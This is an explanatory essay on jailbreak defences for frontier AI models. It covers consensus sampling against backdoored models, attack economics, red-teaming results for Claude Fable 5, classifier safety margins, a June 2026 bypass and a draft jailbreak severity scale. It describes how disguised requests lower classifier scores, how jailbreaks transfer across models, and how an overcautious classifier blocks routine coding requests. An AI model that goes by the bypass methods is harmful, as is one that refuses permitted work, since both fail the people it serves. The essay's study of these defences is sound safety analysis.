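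Consensus sampling also protects against some attacks better than others. Someone who plants a hidden trigger in one of three models gains little, because the other two would still answer safely. But jailbreaks often work on many models at once. If a jailbreak makes all three likely to give the same harmful answer, the guarantee doesn't help, because it only limits the risk to R times a risk that is already large.

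The method also distorts outputs, because it rejects a brilliant answer from the best model if the other models would never write it. Kalai and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, since a model that alone produces such an answer could also be the malicious one. In a service that combined a strong model with two weaker ones, users would lose much of what made the strong model worth using.

### Making attacks expensive

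Developers of deployed systems argue more modestly that a filter is useful if it makes attacks require more resources than they are worth. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't possible for any developer currently. The company aims to make universal jailbreaks very resource-intensive to find, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and use monitoring to shut down the attacks that succeed.

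If an attempt costs $2 in accounts and labour, and one in 1,000 succeeds, the first success costs $2,000 on average. A better filter that catches nine tenths of the attempts that now succeed raises this to $20,000. That would deter a thief who hoped to make $5,000, but not a government. The higher cost would also not matter if a free model with no filter gave the same answer, so the filter matters most for abilities that only the strongest models have.

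Attackers can share what they find, which weakens this argument. One person may spend months on a jailbreak that thousands of others can copy in a minute. The effort required stays high only if the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak before it spreads.

Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, gives a rough idea of the cost for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported these results at its launch in June 2026:

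- An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.
- Outside testing organisations found none either on long agent tasks, although the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.
- One partner tested single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none.
- In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task and could back up and restart after a block. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models.

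AISI's progress is probably the most informative of these, because it shows what skilled testers could do in a short time. Known techniques are a weak test of a filter because its developers could prepare for them. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is only limited reassurance. Participants in Anthropic's February 2025 public challenge found one in about 3,700 hours, and testers who found them at that rate would still find none in 1,000 hours about three quarters of the time.

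### The safety margin

A developer can also make attacks harder by blocking some requests it doesn't consider harmful. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and plainly worded harmful requests score at least 80. If disguising a request can lower its score by up to 30 points, a threshold of 80 misses many disguised requests, but lowering it to 50 catches them all.

The safety margin, the band of scores between 50 and 80, also contains harmless requests. If 0.2% of harmless requests score above 80 and 3% score above 50, the margin raises the false-positive rate fifteenfold. To guard against people who might try to deceive the classifier, the filter blocks more requests from people who never have.

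Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. It trains its cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request, which it described after the model returned in July.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until there are better ways to limit access |
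| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, though the margin causes some blocks |

When a filter's threshold includes a safety margin, many successful jailbreaks do little damage, because an attacker who gets slightly past the threshold reaches only requests that the developer blocked as a precaution. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which gets one specific dangerous behaviour out of the model, is more serious, and a universal jailbreak is more serious still.

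This protection depends on how far a disguise can lower the score. If a disguise lowers a harmful request's score from 90 to 10, the margin in the example doesn't stop the request, but the filter still blocks the harmless requests that score between 50 and 80.

### The bypass of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

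Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company considered the bypass minor. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It objected that recalling a widely used model over one narrow jailbreak would, as a general standard, essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers.

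The comparison with weaker models is a strong argument, though the company making it has an obvious interest in the outcome. If Haiku can write the code, an attacker gains nothing new by getting it from Fable. But the comparison doesn't show whether the same technique would have worked on something more dangerous. The government had reason to want to know, even if a recall was a drastic way to find out.

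Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report. Even with that technique, if up to 1% of attempts got through independently, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have up to a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

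The new classifier also flagged more routine coding and debugging, so much of the burden fell on programmers with harmless requests. It caused the lower software engineering scores that Mercor measured. If Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor, the classifier added little protection against serious attacks. Its main benefit was getting the model back online.

### Grading jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that companies and governments had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

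- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would be.

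How much capability a jailbreak adds depends on what other tools are available at the time. The draft gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software. That jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when the draft assumes no other tool could find Log4Shell. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0. Based on Anthropic's account, the June bypass would probably be CJS-0 too.

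With the scale, both sides in June would have had something specific to argue about, such as which weaker models to use for comparison. But none of the four scores measures how many harmless requests a fix would block. A low-severity jailbreak may be better left open if closing it would interrupt thousands of programmers a day, so a developer needs to estimate that disruption as well as the severity before deciding.
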